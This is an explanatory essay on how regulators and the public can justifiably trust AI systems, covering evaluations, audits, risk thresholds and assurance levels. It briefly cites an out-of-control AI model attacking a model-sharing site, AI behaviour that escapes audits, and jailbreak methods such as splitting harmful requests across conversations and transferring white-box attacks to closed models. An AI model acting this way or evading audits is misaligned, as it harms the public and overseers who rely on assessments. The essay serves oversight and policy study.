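# How regulators and the public can come to trust AI systems for good reasons

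## What justified trust in an AI system means

Justified trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is reliance based on evidence that would have been different if the system were untrustworthy. This matters because most people who depend on AI systems did not build them and cannot inspect them. A hospital buys diagnostic software based on the vendor's figures, a bank lets a language model answer its customers, and the results affect patients and account holders. The difficulty is greatest with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies train and sell to almost every trade. These developers make claims about the safety of their products, and outsiders need a way to judge whether to believe those claims.

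### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Someone who trusts accepts some vulnerability and relies on another party to be able and willing to do a particular thing, but the other party may still fail to do it. Many philosophers add that trust is more than reliance, because a friend who breaks a promise betrays the person who relied on it, while an alarm clock that breaks only disappoints its owner. By that standard, hardly anyone trusts a computer program. Writers on AI generally use the word more loosely, to mean willing reliance despite risk, though the stricter sense still applies to trust in the developer, which can break its promises.

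In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against treating trust as the goal. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only when it is well placed, so an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. An institution cannot obtain trust directly, but it can behave well and supply usable evidence of that, so that people can place or refuse their trust intelligently. For the same reason, O'Neill was critical of opinion polls about trust, which show whom people trust but not whether that trust is deserved.

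People can trust something untrustworthy or mistrust something trustworthy. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), calls these errors misplaced trust and unjustified mistrust. Misplaced trust exposes people to harm. O'Neill's example is the fraudster Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly canny professionals handed billions. Unjustified mistrust deprives people of something that works, as when parents refused the MMR vaccine and left their children open to measles. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) makes the same distinction for individual chatbot answers, using "overreliance" for accepting an incorrect output and "underreliance" for rejecting a correct one. A campaign that raised everyone's trust in AI would reduce unjustified mistrust but increase misplaced trust.

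People can also trust a trustworthy system for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, so a user who judges the model by its interface will often be right. But if somebody made the model worse without telling users, the interface would look as good as before and the user would trust the model just as much. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, even when the model deserves it. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To measure warranted trust, they propose recording how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and then recording their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

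In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers as they went along adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to the model's actual reliability. Participants who got no such feedback showed no significant adjustment. Reliance was high from the start, at 83% on the first trial of one experiment, so trust had more room to fall than to grow. These results suggest that ordinary use may not be enough to show people which systems deserve trust. Prompt feedback is scarcest for the most important failures, which may be rare, delayed or hidden, so someone has to produce evidence about them deliberately.

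Sources differ on whether justified trust can be misplaced. Under CDEI's definition it can't, because people must trust the system and the system must deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which is rational given the evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a trustworthy party, so a person's trust can be justified and still turn out to be misplaced. Defining justified trust by the evidence, as the encyclopedia does, suits buyers and regulators, who can demand better evidence but can't ensure that a well-supported judgment turns out to be right. This definition leaves open how much trust the evidence supports. Ferrario and Loi (2022) make this point against the causal account of warranted trust in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, where they argue that a user's trust might rise and fall with the quality of a medical system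 and still be far too high throughout.

Trust also has to be about something more specific than "the system". Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI refers to a contract, meaning a commitment about how the system will behave, and that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. A medical classifier may do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on others, so the contract has to include the setting. Jacovi and colleagues also describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. The model is useless if its errors are random, but if an explanation reveals that it is right more often about certain groups of loan applicants, a loan officer can rely on it for those groups, even though its average score is the same.

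### Why AI is a hard case

In daily life, people judge trustworthiness from repeated dealings. O'Neill observes that this fails with strangers, opaque institutions and expertise they don't understand, so complex societies build indirect checks such as audits. AI is unusually hard to check in these ways, partly because of how it is made. In an ordinary program, human designers spell out each step, and a reviewer can in principle read the steps and find the faulty one. Developers of AI models instead run a training process that extracts patterns from data, and nobody writes the resulting rule. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the legal scholar Martha Minow explain that an expert can prove that a given training method and dataset produced a model, but not that the model's output is correct for a person who was not in the data. If the model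 predicts whether a student will graduate within four years, for example, nobody can check the prediction when it is made because the outcome is still in the future. Publishing the model is of limited help, because the features that training generates almost never mean anything to human readers, including, according to Dwork and Minow, expert auditors.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad finding. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They make these choices while competing on capability and speed. Some of the secrecy is legitimate,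 since a detailed account of how a safeguard works can help an attacker defeat it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that firms may fear sharing too much when they do not know what an assessor needs.

AI systems also change quickly. A developer can retrain a model, alter the software around it or connect it to new tools, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A buyer with a sound report on last month's version therefore has evidence about a system that may no longer be in use.

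### Technocratic methods

Most proposals for dealing with these difficulties are technocratic, relying on expert measurement and specialised institutions. They give little weight to a system's popularity, its maker's reputation or survey figures on public trust in AI, because each could stay the same while the system got worse. But measurement alone is not enough. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, treats dependability as both an empirical and an institutional question. Tests can establish whether outputs are stable and correct against a reference, but an organisation still has to decide which properties matter, how much variation it will accept, who does the checking and how anyone can challenge the answer.

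One objection is that the public ends up depending on experts it cannot check. Pamuk raises a version of this objection in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that two popular ways of explaining government algorithms promise to empower individuals but both create problematic dependence. Dwork and Minow note that outside review will not promote trust if people distrust the reviewers. O'Neill pointed out that public trust had declined over two or three decades in which accountability became more elaborate. She attributed this partly to real malpractice and partly to information that no layperson could use, such as consent forms that patients sign without understanding. The coincidence proves little about cause, and she partly conceded this when she complained that hardly anyone had investigated it.

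Technocratic methods still require trust, but in a smaller number of assessors rather than a great many AI systems. Outsiders can examine an assessor's independence, qualifications and past errors more easily than the inside of a model. These methods also make it possible to divide up the work of monitoring. Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and they describe an apparent paradox in medicine, that for patients to trust AI in the clinic, they must trust doctors not to trust it completely. Likewise, for the public to trust AI systems, it must trust assessors to stay suspicious of them.

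### The vocabulary of assessment

The terms used in AI assurance do not have agreed meanings. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the UK government, notes that UK organisations use the same word to mean different things, and that usage differs again in other countries. Anyone who commissions an assessment should therefore ask what the assessor will do.

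An evaluation, in the narrow and most common sense, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Someone gives the model tasks, then records and scores its outputs. Jacovi and colleagues call confidence based on such a test extrinsic, and compare it to confidence in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. This is confidence in the test, so it is justified only if the test cases represent the conditions of use, those conditions have not changed since, and the score measures the property in question. The last requirement is easy to miss. For example, there are several mathematical measures of fairness, and each captures a different part of what people mean by the word. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and keep "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing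 power a training run used.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain its behaviour. It can give users a reason to trust a model, much as a doctor can support a diagnosis by citing respectable studies. Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for this trust: the user must understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers sound. It is useful to discover that a text classifier's decisions depend on the number of commas, but a user who has no idea what good reasoning about the task would look like gains nothing, however simple the model is. There is disagreement about whether trust requires interpretability if tests of behaviour are good enough.

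In an audit, outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to examine information security, governance records and internal use of models, as well as the models themselves, because a model that the company never releases can still do damage if somebody steals it or employees use it carelessly. Their proposal grades audits by assurance level, based on how much the auditors rely on the company's word.

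Assurance is the process of producing and communicating warranted confidence, and it includes evaluations and audits. CDEI divides the work into two problems: finding out whether a system is trustworthy (the information problem) and getting the evidence to the people who need it in a form they can use (the communication problem). It takes the structure of an assurance engagement from accountancy. The three parties are the one responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it and the user of the findings. They need an agreed subject matter, criteria to measure it against, sufficient evidence and a stated conclusion. A report that names no criteria doesn't meet these requirements, however much testing went into it.

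In frontier AI, the responsible party is usually the developer. The assessor is any outside person or organisation that examines the system or the company, such as a commercial firm, a non-profit or a government institute. Developers also test their own models and know them best, but *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that they cannot earn trust through self-attestation. Regulators set minimum requirements and can supervise the assessors. Insurers need standardised information about risk before they can price cover, and Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI-related harms entirely. The public includes people who never chose to use the system, such as a job applicant whose form a model has sorted, and CDEI asks that they understand enough about its use to exercise their rights.

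### What a passed test is worth

How far should a good result change anyone's mind? The arithmetic is short, and the figures that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. A test catches the flaw 60% of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Now imagine 1,000 such systems. Of the 100 with the flaw, the test catches 60 and passes 40. Of the 900 without it, the test wrongly flags 45 and passes 855. So 895 systems pass, and 40 of them have the flaw:

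P(flaw given a pass) = 40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%

A pass is useful because it lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. A failure is more informative. Of the 105 systems that fail, 60 have the flaw, so a failure raises the chance from 10% to about 57%.

With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the chance of a flaw after a pass depends on the starting estimate and the detection rate, as follows.

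| Share of flaws the test catches | Starting from a 10% chance | Starting from a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

In the top row, the test flags flawed and sound systems equally often, so a pass doesn't change the probability that a system is flawed and supplies no justified trust, however impressive the certificate. Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions can fail independently. A second pass on a separate test of the same quality would lower the probability of a flaw from 4.5% to about 1.9%, while a pass on a second test that misses exactly the same flaws would leave it unchanged.

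The detection rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to know, because measuring it requires flaws that somebody has already found or planted. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how an audit that counts failures can mislead when this rate is unknown. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are sound and 100 are hidden failures, and the audit finds 60 of the failures. The 40 missed failures are left out of the count, so the audit reports 900 sound actions out of 960, or 93.8%, when the true rate is 90%. An auditor who knows that the method catches 60% of failures can divide 60 by 0.6 to get the full 100 and correct the figure. Otherwise, the auditor can conclude only that the true rate is no higher than the reported one. An audit that estimates a success rate from a sample can instead understate it, for instance by sampling the hardest cases. The paper's toy model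 also has the true rate fall with scale, from 90% to 47.8%. If the audit's detection rate falls in step, which the paper considers plausible for behaviour that was selected because it escapes audits, the reported rate stays roughly constant throughout the decline.

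## Deciding how safe is safe enough

An assessor who has measured how often a system fails still needs a criterion for how much failure is acceptable. The criterion can be a numerical limit on the probability of a stated harm. It can be a capability threshold, which requires the developer to add safeguards once a model has a particular dangerous ability. It can also be a management-process standard, which prescribes how an organisation should find and handle risks.

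### Numerical limits

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Regulators require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives as a probability of the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure comes from. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per ten million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of the total:

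10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

With a limit like this, every manufacturer faces the same requirement and an outsider can redo the calculation. But nobody could confirm the figure by flying the aircraft. If the failure rate is p per hour, the chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and n has to reach about 3/p before that chance drops to 5%. At one failure per billion hours, that takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore measure the failure rates of parts and combine them. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This result holds only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers also look for common causes, such as contaminated fluid, that could stop both at once.

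A language model has no parts with known failure rates, so an assessor has to estimate its failure rate by counting failures in tests. If a model answers ten million test requests without giving a dangerous answer, the statistical "rule of three" implies that its failure rate could still be as high as three in ten million. At a billion requests a day, that would mean 300 dangerous answers daily. This estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but somebody who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works. For disasters that have never happened, assessors have no accident record to check their estimates against.

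Numerical limits work better for narrow systems with frequent, countable errors. If a hospital runs a diagnostic tool on 3,000 past scans of confirmed tumours and the tool misses none, the hospital can be 95% confident that the tool would miss fewer than about one in 1,000 tumours on similar scans.

Aviation regulators also set safety requirements for cases where they can't estimate probabilities. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempts certain cabin safety equipment from its general probability requirement because emergency evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate the likelihood of each scenario. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers must instead include particular design features or pass specific reliability demonstrations.

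### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds also let developers set safety rules without the missing probabilities. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and commits in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the frameworks that companies have published since then as industry-led attempts to define such thresholds. Some frameworks set several thresholds for the same ability. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* summarises Anthropic's policy as of September 2025, under which one level of ability in AI research called for the company's third tier of safeguards and a higher level called for the fourth.

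OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places a model at the "High" threshold if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can measure such a capability directly, so OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are predetermined test scores that suggest a model may have reached the High threshold.

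The framework scored only 10% on whether it expresses risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, because it quantifies the harm in its scenarios but not their probability. Whether a model meets the "significantly increase" threshold also depends on the baseline. As dangerous help becomes easier to get elsewhere, each new model adds less to it and could stay under the threshold while the total danger grows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly argues that "meaningful uplift", a phrase used in thresholds for biological weapons, identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

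Once a model crosses a threshold, somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this job to the developer, which evaluates its own safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) objects that company frameworks almost never address the chance of missing a dangerous capability or the risk left after safeguards. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligent AI, but its questions matter to anyone who has to rely on a framework. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of possessing a dangerous ability, that tests miss the ability 30% of the time, and that safeguards fail 10% of the time when the tests do catch it:

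Ability missed: 0.20 × 0.30 = 6.0%

Ability caught, safeguards fail: 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 1.4%

The total risk is 7.4%, and perfect safeguards would reduce it only to 6%. A framework that describes safeguards at length but gives no estimate for missed capabilities would leave out most of the risk in this example.

Researchers are trying to estimate the missing numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends building thresholds from several elements and estimating them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain events by their probabilities. The paper also acknowledges that no widely agreed criteria exist for when a risk goes from acceptable to intolerable. Better probability estimates would not produce such criteria.

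Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that an index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. The index's grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, reflect the institute's own priorities, but anyone can compare a commitment's old and new text to check whether it was weakened. An assessor who measures a developer against its own framework should therefore state which version applied, since a model may pass only because the company changed the wording.

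### Process standards

The two best-known process standards are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation following NIST's framework specifies why it is developing a system, who the stakeholders are and which settings matter. The main practical attraction of process standards is that an assessor can confirm such steps from documents and interviews, even if nobody knows the system's failure rate.

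Risk management standards do not settle how much risk is acceptable. An organisation sets its own criteria when it plans its risk management, so a cautious company and a reckless one can both conform. Ziosi and colleagues point out that standards also define risk differently. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people, while ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still endanger other people.

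ISO/IEC 42001 also deals mainly with narrow AI, because its drafters did most of their work before general-purpose systems emerged. Risk planning normally starts from a system's intended use, which is hard to define for a model that people use for almost anything. Planners must also anticipate misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

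Good procedures do not guarantee a good system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* uses the example of cars, which buyers trust partly because of how they are built, but also because they have passed tests and somebody tracks incidents once they are on the road. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an outside assessment of both process and outcomes, and tried it on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency. They do not claim to show that better processes cause better outcomes, and they say that showing this would take long-term studies across many fields. For now, a certificate of conformity is good evidence that an organisation has been diligent, but weaker evidence of how its system behaves.

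*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that minimum standards may also discourage companies from doing more, because buyers and investors can't see any extra effort and so don't pay for it. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper proposes independent certification that combines a governance baseline with verified evidence of benefit in actual use. This would give companies a reason to exceed the minimum, but it would also require more value judgments, since somebody would have to decide which benefits count and whether a gain for one group makes up for harm to another.

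### Who decides

The case for leaving these decisions to experts rests on competence and speed. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a "technical deficit" in which legislatures and regulators have great difficulty translating legal requirements into technical ones quickly. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a competitive market of licensed, expert-led verifiers, with the builder, the tester and the standard-setter kept separate. Fathom promotes this model, so it is not a neutral source. *Check Before Launch*, from the US think tank Third Way, adds that politicised decisions might let more dangerous models onto the market. An expert panel that applies a published test should at least be more predictable.

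But expertise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may be able to estimate that a model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, but has no special authority on whether its benefits justify that chance. Technical knowledge also doesn't explain why OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties rather than hundreds. Hadfield and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) accept this objection. They call it a "democratic deficit" when industry supplies the technical standards and so makes choices that belong to publicly accountable actors.

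The people most affected by AI safety standards are often absent when those standards are set. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, set out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment in September 2026. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built scheme could overlook the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), observes that there is little agreement on what the key risks are, which gives a lot of power to whoever lists them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT found that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and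 liberties. For example, a standard that covers only harms with thousands of casualties would not protect a job applicant rejected by a biased model.

CDT also warns of regulatory capture and of "regulatory moats", requirements that shield established companies from competition. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs a bill to embed outside evaluators in frontier companies, and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Industry support for a standard is a reason to find out who drafted it and who can afford to comply, though such support doesn't make the standard bad.

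A company can benefit from a vague standard as much as from a favourable one. A White House accord of September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside assessors, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.

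### Dividing the decision

A common reply to the democratic objection is that elected bodies can set the tolerance while experts measure against it. In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, for example, the government sets the required outcomes and companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Aviation already divides the work similarly, with public authorities setting the limit of one in a billion and engineers doing the calculations.

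This works only if the experts can measure what the elected body has limited. Suppose a parliament bans any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing mass deaths. No assessor can measure that, so the experts would instead limit something they can measure, perhaps the model's score on a biology test, and that would become the real limit. They would also decide how much benefit of the doubt to give the developer when there is little evidence, which could matter more than the official number.

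Legislators can take back some of that discretion. They can specify which harms an assessment must cover and whether the developer has to prove safety or the assessor has to prove danger. They can require particular protections without waiting for an estimate of how likely the harm is, as the FAA does for evacuation equipment. They also have to decide what happens after a bad result, because outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own, as CDT's Miranda Bogen argues in Broadband Breakfast.

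Even when an elected government sets the tolerance, voters may not know what it is, in which case they can't object to it. To support an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept it confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish it. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies amid criticism that they had revealed very little about how they test the models.

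New York City's elected council publicly chose a harm to measure, race and gender bias in automated hiring tools, but its 2021 law has had disappointing results. The law requires an independent bias audit every year, and employers must post the report publicly. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law gave employers wide discretion to decide whether it covered their tools.

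## Choosing what to examine and getting access to it

A developer that chooses what outsiders may examine has much the same advantage as New York's employers, because it can offer its safest product and withhold the rest. Whoever commissions an assessment has to decide before testing starts what the assessor will examine and what the developer must provide.

### A model, a system or a company

Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as standing instructions, filters that block certain requests and answers, a memory of past conversations, and tools for searching the web or running code. A company usually has many models and systems running at once, along with the computers they need and the people who decide how to use them.

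What to examine depends on the decision that the assessment will inform. A hospital buying software that summarises patient notes needs evidence about that software, tested with the settings the hospital will use. A government worried that a developer might cause a disaster needs evidence about the whole company. The hospital also has to consider the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

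One proposal is for audits of AI developers to cover four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The list was checked against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except incidents that did not involve frontier AI and incidents without very significant harm. The second exception is open to dispute because someone has to judge which harms are significant. The list also omits slow social changes, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

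An auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. This happens, for example, when the auditor sees only the most visible or best-behaved product. Developers also keep early versions of their models, research models, previews for business partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable finding about the main chatbot, even if true, may not be evidence about any of these.

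Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by an out-of-control OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing still holds. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had already planned to assess each company as an entity in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and it ran a pilot at four developers in 2026.

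Testing the parts of an AI system separately can make the whole look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still help if a user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces across separate conversations. A developer can also connect the model to tools and let it work unsupervised for hours, which gives it chances to do harm that it didn't have in a chat window. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

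Auditors can also overlook weak internal security. A company might protect its public service well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, yet store the model's weights on a poorly defended server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the service's filters, so an audit of only the public service would miss the most serious weakness. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and they expect there are more cases the public doesn't know about.

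In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss moving the focus of audits from individual models to the organisations that build them. But auditing a whole company is slower and more expensive, and few assessors have all the necessary skills. A narrow assessment is still useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. A report on one product should name the version and settings examined, and list the company's other models and systems as unexamined.

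### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level includes all the access that the lower levels provide.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Continuous |
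| **Access** | Queries to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety documents; interviews across departments | Full model internals and training data; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; short-notice visits to facilities |
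| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that the model tested is the one in use | Automated monitoring; interpretability research; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
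| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Most concealment; major secret training runs; serious misstatements | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
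| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Outlook in January 2026** | Achievable now | Near-term goal for the leading developers | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" has therefore told buyers how thorough the audit was, but they still need to ask what the auditor found.

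AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other industries. Auditors would typically report that they queried a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is better than the company's own assurance, but it applies to one system for a short time. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, because the other levels cost more and take longer to set up. They describe their cost figures as loose, very uncertain estimates.

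At AAL-2, auditors gather most of their evidence directly, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions last year and broke its own rules in 40 of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has only about a 1% chance of missing every breach. If the company broke its rules just four times, the same sample has a 65% chance of missing all four. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to detect widespread breaches than a rare but serious one, such as managers releasing a model without the required tests. Auditors can improve their chances by examining the highest-risk decisions, provided that the company's list of decisions is complete.

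AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with companies that set out to deceive. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a sceptic who believed the company would cheat at every opportunity. AAL-4 is for situations where that suspicion is normal, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

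By December 2026, access had improved faster than the rest of the scheme. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that resembled AAL-1. METR queried the final model and a version without safeguards, read the model's unedited reasoning, and relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Its four-company pilot, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came closer to AAL-2 because METR also obtained non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their most capable internal models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive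 had promised.

AAL-2 was therefore within reach at one or two companies, but AAL-3 still looked distant. An AAL-3 auditor could demand to see any system or question anyone, which employees normally can't do. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their work, and a reliable way to discover secret training runs. Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that as late as September there was no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The early-2027 date for AAL-3 now seems optimistic, though Brundage and colleagues made it conditional on large investments.

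### What different kinds of access make possible

The case for examining more than a model's answers comes largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, in which auditors send inputs and read outputs. The paper compares this with three deeper kinds of access.

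| Access | What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Standard tests; attacks devised by hand or borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | The weights, the activity inside the model, and the ability to train it further | Much faster attacks; interpretability; a search for dormant abilities |
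| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests | Tracing faults to their causes; aiming new tests at gaps in the old ones |

Attacks, meaning inputs designed to make a system fail, illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access. A model that classifies photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 150,528 numbers as input. An assessor with black-box access can find out how each number affects the answer by changing them one at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries. An assessor with white-box access can find all these effects, together called the gradient, with a single calculation that runs backwards through the model. The assessor then changes the picture slightly in the most damaging direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the model fails.

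Text is harder to attack in this way, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think people working only from outputs would be very unlikely to discover them. Black-box testers can benefit from these methods indirectly, by running a white-box attack on an openly available model and trying the result on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which outsiders could only query, came from this approach.

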